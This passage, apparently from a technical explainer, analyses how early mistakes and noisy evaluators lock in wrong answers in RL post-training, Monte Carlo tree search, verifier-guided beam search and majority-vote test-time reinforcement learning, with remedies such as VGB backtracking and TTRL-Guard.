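A small shift helped, but a large one hurt. One plausible reason is that eight answers give only a rough estimate of a strategy's success rate, with a standard error of up to 0.18, so a large shift reinforces early luck as well as real differences between strategies.

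A good answer can become rarer even without unlucky sampling. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE with exact average updates. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. One update with a step size of 1 raises the average reward from 0.73 to 0.76, but lowers the best answer's probability from 10% to 9.7%. The second-best answer gets a larger boost because it is already common.

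Huang and colleagues constructed a more extreme case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training then makes this answer exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises at every step. A KL penalty that ties the policy to the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is also too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare. The policy eventually recovers, but the number of updates this takes grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases. Best-of-n would find the best answer in a handful of samples from the starting model.

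Their remedy is to reset the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at regular intervals. The penalty can then be strong, because it limits the change in each stage of training but not the total change. If each stage is solved accurately enough, the model still gives a best answer at least half as often as the starting model did for most questions. The full guarantee, including the number of updates, covers a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed, and assumes correct rewards. With a flawed evaluator, resetting the reference would also remove the pull towards the starting model that helps limit overoptimisation.

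## Tree search with wrong early values

In policy-gradient training, early luck affects the model's weights. Tree search leaves the weights unchanged, but it keeps a score and a visit count for each partial solution it has tried and uses them to choose where to search next. A low early score can therefore keep the search away from the best answer, even if every reward it has received is correct.

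### Monte Carlo tree search

The tree search described earlier is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Until its budget runs out, it repeatedly selects a path down the tree, expands the node at the end, evaluates the new node, and backpropagates the result, updating the averages and visit counts of the nodes above it. It evaluates a node either by continuing to a final answer and scoring that answer or by applying a value network.

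The standard selection rule, UCT, adds the UCB1 exploration bonus for bandits to each child's average result:

Q + √(2 ln N / n),

where Q is the child's average, n is its number of visits and N is its parent's.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for go, chess and shogi, uses a different bonus:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here c is a constant, and P is the probability that a trained policy network assigns to the move before any search. The network's initial probabilities therefore affect the whole search. Suppose c is 2, strategy A averages 0.60, and strategy B averages 0.55 after 20 visits. The search returns to B once the parent has had about 300 visits if the network gave B a probability of 10%, but only after about 6,200 if it gave B 1%.

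Under both rules, as with UCB1 in bandits, the search eventually revisits every node, but this may take a very long time. Each option's rewards in a bandit problem come from a fixed distribution, whereas a node's average in a tree also depends on which of its descendants the search has tried. A node's true value is that of the best leaf below it. Until the search finds that leaf, the average is too low, and the bonus doesn't account for this error.

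### The D-chain

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem called the D-chain to show how much harm wrong early values can do. The search faces up to D choices in a row, and at each one it can exit or continue. The reward for exiting is 1 − 1/D at the first choice, 1 − 2/D at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. The reward for continuing every time is 1. With D = 25, the exit rewards start at 0.96, 0.92 and 0.88, and the best leaf lies beyond the worst exit.

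Suppose the search has reached one of these choices N times and continued n times. Until it finds the reward of 1, its average from continuing is at least 1/D below the reward for exiting. It continues only if the exploration bonus makes up the difference. Coquelin and Munos considered a variant of UCT with a larger, polynomial bonus, √(√N/n). In this variant, continuing requires √(√N/n) ≥ 1/D, or

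N ≥ (n/D²)².

Each choice therefore needs roughly N²/D⁴ visits, where N is the number of visits the next choice needs. Because of this repeated squaring, the total number of visits grows as a double exponential of the depth.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the proof to AlphaZero's rule. The table gives the paper's lower bounds on the number of trajectories (passes from the root to a leaf) before the search first finds the best leaf.

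| Selection rule | Depth | Trajectories needed | Leaves in a full binary tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCT with polynomial bonus | 25 | at least 2^1024 | 2^25, about 34 million |
| AlphaZero, with c = 4 | 20 | at least 2^2048 | 2^20, about 1 million |

The paper's simplified formulas are too loose to give these figures. At depth 25, for instance, the formula for the polynomial variant gives only 2^16. The figures follow from applying the paper's full inequalities one level at a time. For the polynomial variant, the required visits, counting up from the last choice, begin 1, 3, 7, 15, 33, 72. They reach about a billion after 16 levels and exceed 10^800 at the root. Ordinary UCT does even worse because its logarithmic bonus grows more slowly. Its bound is a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the depth.

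These bounds describe a worst case under specific assumptions. The policy network gives both actions a probability of one half, and the search uses plain averages, with no value network to raise the estimate for the long path. The search would do better with a network that favoured continuing and worse with one that favoured exiting. It also revisits leaves whose rewards it has already received. If it never visited a leaf twice, it would solve the 25-step chain in 26 trajectories. Orseau and Munos suggest replacing the leaves with endless subtrees to rule out this shortcut.

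The search eventually finds the best leaf, so this is an extreme case of slow correction, not lock-in. The exits' scores are exactly right, but the search underrates the branch it has barely explored.

Coquelin and Munos propose safer rules. One multiplies the exploration bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. This avoids the failure, but the search then divides its visits almost evenly between branches for a time exponential in D, even on easy problems. Another sets each node's upper bound to the highest upper bound among its children, instead of an average plus a bonus, so a single unexplored leaf can keep the bounds of all its ancestors high.

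### When the verifier is wrong too

Tree search with a language model usually has no exact rewards to average, so it relies on a process verifier, which scores unfinished solutions and is often wrong about them. The search can also explore only the continuations that the model samples. If the model samples eight first steps and all of them are bad, revisiting them any number of times won't help.

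In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that a verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. On 23 sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 72.7% with best-of-8, 71.9% with the best version of beam search and 71.2% with MCTS. These differences were not statistically significant, but tree search generated considerably more text. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, solved only 46.0%.

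At each step of a solution, beam search generates several continuations of every partial solution it has kept, scores them all, keeps the highest-scoring few and permanently discards the rest. If a search discards every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, that search is strictly locked in, because it can't recover even if all later scores are correct.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied how often this happens. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently, using two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, while a process reward model scores each step for correctness. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished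 solution was right.

Guided search led when each method produced few solutions but fell behind as the number grew. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. It was already behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. Search with the outcome value model trailed by about 10 points at 32 solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, search trailed at 32 solutions by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the process reward model. Beam search fell behind even though it used more computation, generating eight candidates per step for each solution it kept.

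The table shows the difference in coverage between guided search and repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models on MATH. Level 5 problems are the hardest. In the last column, neither the model nor the verifier had trained on Level 5.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
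| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The researchers found that in 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the value model, the search had generated a valid partial solution at some step but discarded it because the verifier ranked it too low. In the others, the search reached a step where it generated no valid candidate. A partial solution counted as valid if at least one of its sampled completions (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. A lucky completion could make a poor partial solution count as valid, so these percentages may overstate how often the verifier was at fault.

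Coverage also favours repeated sampling, whose solutions are more varied. Coverage is the right measure when a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer, as in formal proof. Without such a checker, a system has to choose among the 32 solutions using an imperfect verifier, which may select a wrong one.

Early scores have some value. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports that solutions with a low score at the first step rarely reach the acceptance threshold later. However, this result compares early scores with later scores rather than with whether the solutions were correct, and a verifier that repeated the same mistake throughout would produce the same pattern. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, discarding a partial solution is safe only if a sound test rules it out, and learned verifiers generally aren't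 guaranteed to be sound.

### How small errors compound

Long solutions give a verifier more chances to make a fatal mistake. If a search has a 1% chance of discarding its last valid partial solution at each step, it will still have a valid one about 90% of the time after 10 steps, but only 37% after 100.

Generating more candidates doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one viable candidate is better than several equally bad dead ends by one standard deviation of the noise in the verifier's scores. A single dead end outscores it 24% of the time, but at least one of seven does so about 62% of the time. This problem, known as the optimizer's curse, recurs at every step of the search. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse it in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, using a model in which both bias and noise are largest at the first steps.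 Keeping several partial solutions reduces the risk, because the search then loses all viable candidates only if several dead ends outscore every one of them.

Small errors can also compound when the search chooses at random instead of taking the highest score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives a simple example. A model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the task is to sample evenly from the strings without a *c*. The verifier is accurate except that it overrates by 10% any partial string ending in *a*. A sampler that chooses each letter in proportion to these scores picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, this makes the string of all *a*'s about 100 times too likely.

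In another of their examples, the verifier's scores are correct but arrive one step late. All possible next steps then get the same score, so the scores don't help the sampler choose between them. The next score shows whether the choice was good, but a sampler that only moves forward can't use that information.

### Random backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called VGB, can delete its latest step as well as add a new one. At each move, it assigns these weights:

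- going back one step: V(current)
- adding a particular step: π(step) × V(after the step)

V is the verifier's score for a partial solution, and π is the model's probability of writing the step. VGB stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it chooses a move at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

VGB can use later scores to correct an earlier one. The weight for going back is the partial solution's score, and the weight for going forward is the average score of its continuations, weighted by π. If the verifier is exact, these are equal, and VGB is equally likely to go either way. If the partial solution scores 0.60 but its continuations average 0.20, VGB goes back 75% of the time when it moves. If the two values are swapped, it goes back 25% of the time.

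In the long run, VGB crosses the link between a partial solution and its extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the extension's probability under the model times its score. A complete answer has only one link, to its last unfinished version. How often VGB visits that answer therefore depends only on the answer's probability and final score, and errors in the intermediate scores cancel out.

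Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB comes as close as desired to the correct distribution over complete answers if two conditions hold. The final score must be exact, and every intermediate score must be within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of moves grows as

H² · (1 + ε)⁴,

where H is the number of steps in an answer. Scores that are off by up to a factor of two multiply the bound by 16 but do not change the final distribution. A run may end on an unfinished answer, and repeating it until it ends on a complete one raises the total to about H³ moves. A known modification reduces this to about H². In contrast, sampling complete answers until one passes can take exponentially long in H.

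Under these conditions, wrong intermediate scores make correction slow but do not cause lock-in. If the verifier gives a viable partial solution a score of exactly zero, the conditions fail and VGB never visits that solution. Without an exact final score, no method can guarantee the correct distribution. A weaker result holds in that case, and it requires the errors to be small only on average. VGB then gives most good answers a probability not too far below the correct one, but the bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵.

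They tested VGB on small problems:

- In the three-letter task with trained verifiers, VGB's outputs were closer to the correct distribution than those of forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.
- When a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets, none of the standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
- When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python code, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for forward-only sampling. The differences in variety and data types were within the margin of error.
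- When the same model wrote sentences without the letter e, another language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent.

VGB usually needed more computation than forward-only sampling. The program also stopped at the first complete answer, which the proof doesn't allow and which could bias the results. None of these tests involved long mathematical reasoning, so they don't show that VGB would fix the failures that Yu, Li and Wang found.

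Two papers extend VGB to other kinds of generative model. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in the words of a text in any order, where backtracking means blanking out a word again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts the method to continuous outputs and comes close to testing directly for lock-in. The researchers varied only the size of the intermediate errors and kept the final reward exact. The backtracking method reached similar accuracy at every error level but took longer when the errors were larger. With large errors, the forward-only methods produced some types of output too often and others too rarely.

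### Keeping more options open

Other methods try to avoid discarding good partial solutions. Yu, Li and Wang replaced strict ranking with random selection that favoured high scores. With this change, the share of steps at which the search kept a valid partial solution rose by up to 6.1 percentage points on MATH, and by up to 11.8 points on problems of a difficulty level missing from training. They did not report how many more problems this would solve.

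Joo and Klabjan select partial solutions that have high scores but differ from each other, so that if the verifier overrates one line of reasoning, variations of it can't fill the whole set. The method improved on ordinary verifier-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead trains the verifier to estimate how reliable each of its scores is, so that a search can continue partial solutions whose value is still uncertain.

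*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu et al., 2025) studies particle filtering, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. After each step, it draws the next set at random from the current one, favouring solutions with high scores and allowing duplicates. Overconfident early scores can quickly fill the set with copies of a few solutions. Giannone and colleagues therefore make the draw more even when a few solutions dominate, but only in the first half of the search.

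With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 19.8% to 25.1%. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 21.6% to 21.0%. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a five-point gain means solving between one and two more problems on average. The researchers note that the benefit shrinks as the number of partial solutions grows, and that the method can't correct a verifier that is consistently wrong.

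Early commitment also affects AI agents that research questions online. *TreeSeeker* (2026) points out that an agent following a single line of inquiry may keep building on weak early evidence. Its method organises the inquiry as a tree so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try another path.

When a search can backtrack, its tree can have exponentially many branches, so MCTS may use most of its budget on the first few steps and then have to finish the solution without guidance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* by limiting the number of partial solutions at each depth. Their search uses a UCT-like formula to choose which one to extend, adds one step and updates the averages. After completing a solution, it can delete all partial solutions that share the same opening to make room for different approaches.

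The table gives averages for a 14-billion-parameter model on two years of the AIME, a coding benchmark and a set of logic puzzles.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Beam search | 40.7 | 47.9 |
| MCTS | 41.2 | 115.4 |
| Width-limited search, basic version | 41.7 | 20.9 |
| Width-limited search, with deletion and early stopping | 45.7 | 29.7 |

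The basic version was only slightly more accurate than MCTS, but it used less than a fifth of the tokens. Most of the accuracy gain came from deleting openings that had already led to a complete solution. This forces the search to explore regardless of the verifier's scores.

Xu and colleagues also report that the search backtracked at least once on almost every AIME problem it solved, though that alone doesn't show that backtracking was necessary. The 19 cases in which the search reached a wrong final answer, backtracked and then found the right one are stronger evidence. But best-of-n also gets several attempts, so it might have solved some of these problems without backtracking.

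The width limit can itself cause lock-in. Once a depth is full, the basic version can no longer extend any partial solution at a shallower depth. If all the partial solutions at the full depth contain a fatal mistake, the search can't go back far enough to avoid it, even if the verifier is perfect from then on. Deleting the opening steps of a completed solution can free space at that depth and let the search return to earlier steps.

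## Self-training on majority votes

The tree searches above relied on a separately trained verifier. A developer who has neither a verifier nor an answer key can sample many answers from a model, treat the most frequent one as correct, and train the model to produce it. The model is then its own evaluator, so every update changes the scores as well as the answers.

### How test-time reinforcement learning works

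The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply it directly to the questions of a benchmark, without the answer key:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most frequent result.
3. Every answer with that result gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
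4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

The updated model then votes again. Training made ten passes through the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 80 passes through the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters.

A correct answer has a true value of 1, and a wrong answer has a true value of 0. The vote gives every answer its true value when the model's most common answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, the vote overrates it by 1 and underrates the correct answer by 1, the largest possible error in comparing the two.

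Collecting more votes does not correct the majority answer when the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the vote's error into sampling variation and the bias that arises in this case. They note that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

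### How a small lead grows

Suppose that strategy A gives the wrong answer to a question, strategy B gives the right one, and the model uses A 55% of the time. A wins a vote of three if it produces at least two of the three answers, which has a probability of

0.55³ + 3 · 0.55² · 0.45 = 0.575.

The vote therefore turns a 55% share into a 57.5% chance of reward. With 64 votes and ties broken at random, A would win about 79% of the time.

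Let p be A's probability, and suppose the model moves a small fraction α of the way towards the winner after each vote of three. The average change in p is then α times

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

An even split is unstable, and the leading answer tends to gain, as in the urn where the majority colour among three drawn balls decides the next colour. If α is 0.1, A rises from 55% to 95% in roughly 60 rounds on the average path.

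The same expression describes a policy trained by rewarding each answer with its probability of agreeing with another random sample. The reward is p for A and 1 − p for B, and p changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference between these rewards. With an answer key, the rewards would be 0 for A and 1 for B, so the drift would be −p(1 − p). At p = 0.55, this is ten times as strong as the drift from voting and in the opposite direction. Even occasional use of an answer key could therefore outweigh the vote while the two strategies are close in probability. When p is near 1, the two drifts are almost equal in size.

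### A race between two close answers

If votes followed the average drift exactly, A would always win from 55%. But real votes are random, so a few chance votes for B could push B past one half, after which the drift would favour B.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. They first assume that each answer has its own adjustable parameter. Let g be the leader's initial advantage in log-odds and η the effective step size, which is the learning rate times the sensitivity of the gap to an update. For small steps, the runner-up wins with probability

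P(Z > g / (s√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and s measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If several answers start almost level, the winner is the one with the highest sum of its starting score and its own normal noise. Answers that start clearly behind have almost no chance.

For two answers and groups of eight votes, the paper's formula for s gives about 0.49. A's lead of 55% to 45% is a gap of 0.20 in log-odds. B would win about 10% of the time with a step size of 0.1, and about 1% of the time with 0.03. Chance matters more with larger steps because fewer votes determine the outcome. A small step size makes the outcome more predictable, but that helps only if the initial leader is correct.

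Randomness matters most early, while the two answers are close, because each vote can change the leader and the drift then amplifies whatever lead results. Once one answer is far ahead, a few votes for the other make little difference. In the paper's simulations, the leader usually changed for the last time long before any answer reached 95%.

In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights, which shifts the starting probabilities at which the two leading answers, A and B, are equally likely to win. Suppose a third answer, C, is well behind. The votes keep lowering C's probability, and each update also affects A and B. If A depends on many of the same weights as C, lowering C pulls A down more than B, so A needs a head start to have an even chance. In one of the paper's three-answer examples, A and B are equally likely to win when A starts at about 41.7%, B at 38.3% and C at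 20%. With a slightly smaller lead, A would usually lose.

### Forecasts made before training

Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They chose 500 questions for each of three models with about 1, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each run trained a model on one question until an option reached a probability of 95%.

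Before training, the researchers measured how a weight update for one option would affect the other nine. They then simulated each run 2,000 times with these measurements held fixed to estimate the probability that the initial leader would win. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to the actual outcomes, using features of the model's starting probabilities.

The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The comparison leaves out runs in which the simulation gave one outcome a probability of at least 99%.

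| Model | Runs | Simulation | Fitted regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

The simulation outperformed the regression, even though the regression was fitted to the outcomes. The simulation's probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the largest, so they were more useful for ranking runs than as exact odds.

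The researchers had also committed in advance to the simple formula that ignores how answers affect each other, and it failed badly. To match the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results, they would have had to multiply the step size by 12 to 40. A corrected formula that includes the shift in the boundary did almost as well as the simulation. They computed its predictions only after training, but had fixed its code before the comparison.

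On some questions, the most common answer was wrong at the start and the second most common was correct. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correct answer went on to win in 19% of these cases with 4 votes per step, 15% with 8 or 16, and 12% with 32. More votes make the voting more precise, so a wrong leader is less likely to be overtaken. They should also make a correct leader less likely to lose by chance.

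In 28 further runs, the researchers trained on 64 questions together and continued for 300 steps. An option reached 95% in 1,792 cases, and no other option overtook it in any of them. The vote was still the only source of reward, so these runs don't show what a correct evaluator would have done.

The experiments are also simpler than ordinary TTRL. Each answer was a single letter, whereas a model that solves a mathematics problem can reach the same result through many chains of reasoning. The training had no KL penalty or exploration bonus. A strong enough KL penalty would preserve some of the losing answer's probability. If two answers start at 55% and 45%, with a reward gap of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the loser would end with a probability of about 10%. With a weight of 0.1, its probability would be about 1 in 27,000.

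### What happens to individual problems

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems as three models, which wrote out their reasoning, went through TTRL. They compared each problem's accuracy at the first three checkpoints with its accuracy at the last five. On MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME combined, 44.5% of problems were right throughout, 21.6% degraded, and only 0.7% went from almost never solved to usually solved.

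The results varied widely between models. The table shows the results for MATH-500.

| Model | Degraded (%) | Learned (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8 | 0.2 | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 0.6 | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52.9 → 89.1 |

The damage was worst when a model could solve many of the problems but not reliably. Llama solved almost nothing on the 2025 AIME, so it had few correct answers to lose. Qwen3-4B was usually right early in training, so the vote mostly reinforced correct answers.

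Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the period in which a correct answer can still win the vote. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. The share of sampled answers that were correct fell from 41.1% while the votes were unsettled to 3.3% after they settled. Accuracy rarely recovered on problems where it had fallen. This resembles the race between two close answers, although the researchers did not calculate each answer's chance of winning.

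Their warning sign is the flip rate, the share of problems whose most frequent answer changes from one step to the next. It peaks early in training and then collapses before average accuracy visibly falls. A developer can measure it without an answer key. But votes also stop changing when a model settles on the right answer, so a falling flip rate shows that the majority answers are becoming fixed, but not whether they are correct.

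The 31-to-1 ratio of degraded to learned problems may be too high. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy falls from 60% to 39%, but one that rises from 40% to 90% doesn't count as learned, because learned problems must start below 15%. Improvement before the early checkpoints may also go uncounted.

About four-fifths of the degraded cases come from Llama on MATH-500, and the figures reported for that run are hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues classify 2.8% of the problems as right throughout and 36.4% as always wrong, and they report that the degraded ones lost 63 percentage points on average. That implies a final accuracy of about one-third at most, yet they report 52.1%. Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on the same benchmark and reached 61.6%. Lin and colleagues probably observed real damage, but their Llama run is a poor basis for estimating its usual extent.

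### Why average accuracy still rises

TTRL can make a model worse at many problems and still raise its average accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two possible answers each, and on each question it gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the more likely answer is correct on six of the questions, average accuracy starts at 52%. Once training makes the model always give the answer that was initially more likely, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now always fails four questions that it used to get right 40% of the time.

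If training only reinforced the initial favourites, final accuracy could not exceed the share of questions on which those favourites were right. But Zuo and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 percentage points above its initial majority-vote accuracy on the AMC, a set of mathematics competition problems. The favourite must therefore have changed from wrong to right on many questions. TTRL also improved performance on benchmarks it had not trained on.

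Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit". On the 2024 AIME, the vote initially chose the right answer to only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most did not match the vote and correctly received 0. The 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model was right only 12.9% of the time, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct 87% of the time without teaching it anything. The rewards that matter most are those for the leading answer and the correct answer, and when these differ, the vote rewards the leading answer and gives the correct one 0.

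Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its answers properly rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Many of its early failures therefore can't have been due to hard mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained it on the easiest problems, its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy rose to 71.2%.

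Training on one question can also correct another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates from votes with updates from an answer key in five models. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in a question's answers came from its own votes, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

Whether wrong votes do harm depends on how their errors add up. If the errors for 256 questions push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined size grows with the square root of 256, or 16, while correct signals that share a direction can grow in proportion to 256. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors largely canceled. After allowing for sampling noise, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average from the answer key. In the first training batch for one model, 76 questions had a wrong majority,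 but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

They also flipped some of the answer key's rewards. Flipping up to 30% at random did not change the direction of the average update, but flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, did. Majority voting is therefore most dangerous when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions.

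On problems outside the training set, wrong majority answers became right about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. Training with the answer key still ended with higher majority accuracy, so the two methods were not equivalent over a whole run, even though their individual updates were similar.

Batch size may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Lin and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step, while Lin and colleagues used 8 and went through the same problems 30 or 60 times. In the multiple-choice experiments by Hwang and colleagues, a question's own votes accounted for 58% of the push on the gap between its leading answers in batches of 4 questions, 24% in batches of 16 and 8% in batches of 64. A wrong vote therefore affects its own question much more in a small batch. Repeating the same problems also lets the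 same error accumulate, a risk that Wilson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Testing whether a locked answer can be reopened

None of these experiments establishes lock-in in the strict sense, because none replaced the vote with a correct evaluator after a wrong answer had taken over. Lin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they observed it while the vote was still rewarding the wrong answer, so persistent bias could produce the same result.

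A direct test of lock-in would start with a model that has settled on wrong answers to a known set of questions. One copy would keep training on majority votes, and a second would switch to training on an answer key. A third run would train on the answer key from the original model, before any self-training. The early votes caused lock-in only if the second run never matched the third's accuracy, however long it trained.

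The result would probably depend on when the switch happened. If the correct answer still has a probability of 3%, it appears in about 62% of groups of 32 samples, so training with the answer key can reinforce it. At 0.01%, it appears in only about 0.3% of groups. Recovery could then take far longer than is practical for a developer, even if it is certain eventually, as it is for ordinary policy gradient on simple bandits.

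The test should also include a copy that trains with an answer key only on other questions. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that this could reopen some locked questions without the copy first sampling the correct answer to them. But they studied questions where the majority answer was wrong, and a wrong majority is much easier to overturn than a wrong answer with a probability of 95% or more.

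### Slowing the vote down

Lin and colleagues tried to keep correct minority answers alive without using an answer key. Their method, TTRL-Guard, combines three interventions:

- **Reward scaling** reduces the rewards for a question while its most frequent answer keeps changing.
- **Minority preservation** gives a small reward to other answers that win at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the flip rate is high.
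- **Sparse updating** skips most updates on a question that was once contested but now has a dominant answer.

The table gives average accuracy across the four mathematics benchmarks, as a percentage.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| TTRL with reward scaling | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| TTRL with minority preservation | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
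| TTRL with sparse updating | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| All three | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

Each intervention helped on average, and the combination worked best. For Llama on MATH-500, accuracy fell markedly on 28.0% of problems with the combination, down from 60.2%. The share of problems that went from almost never solved to usually solved rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the combination mainly protected correct answers the model already had.

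With Llama, TTRL-Guard reached 57.3% on MATH-500, above the researchers' own TTRL run but below the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues reported for plain TTRL, so some of the apparent benefit may come from repairing a weak baseline. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 15.6% to 24.1%, but the test has 30 problems, so the gain is only two or three more correct answers.

These interventions cannot distinguish a correct minority answer from a wrong one. Minority preservation supports any answer with enough votes, and larger minority rewards lowered accuracy in the researchers' tests. Skipping updates can stop a wrong answer from gaining more votes, but it doesn't bring the right one back.

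Other methods that train without an answer key have the same limitation. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote reduces dozens of answers to a single label and discards the information in the minority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies strict criteria before treating a majority answer as correct, and labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions where the vote is sensitive to sampling. Their method matched or beat the strongest TTRL baseline in 24 of 30 settings, but they designed it to limit the effects of sampling variation, not to detect wrong answers that the model strongly favours.

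### Adding outside evidence

Outside evidence can correct a vote when the wrong answer is more popular. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn each answer's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the answer, that answer counts as several votes, typically five, instead of one. Training then proceeds as in TTRL, with the winner of the weighted vote as the target.

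Suppose the check passes half of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones. A right answer then has an average weight of 3, and a wrong one 1.8. If wrong strategy A produces 55% of the answers and right strategy B 45%, their average totals are 0.99 for A and 1.35 for B, so B usually wins. The unstable balance point for A's share moves from 50% to 62.5%. An imperfect check can therefore overcome a narrow wrong majority, but A would still take over if it started at 70%.

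Liao and colleagues tested the method with five models on three mathematics benchmarks. It beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, but many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. The verifier was right about 73% of the time, so excluding the answers that failed its check worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed. A very weak verifier made the training labels less stable than an ordinary vote did.

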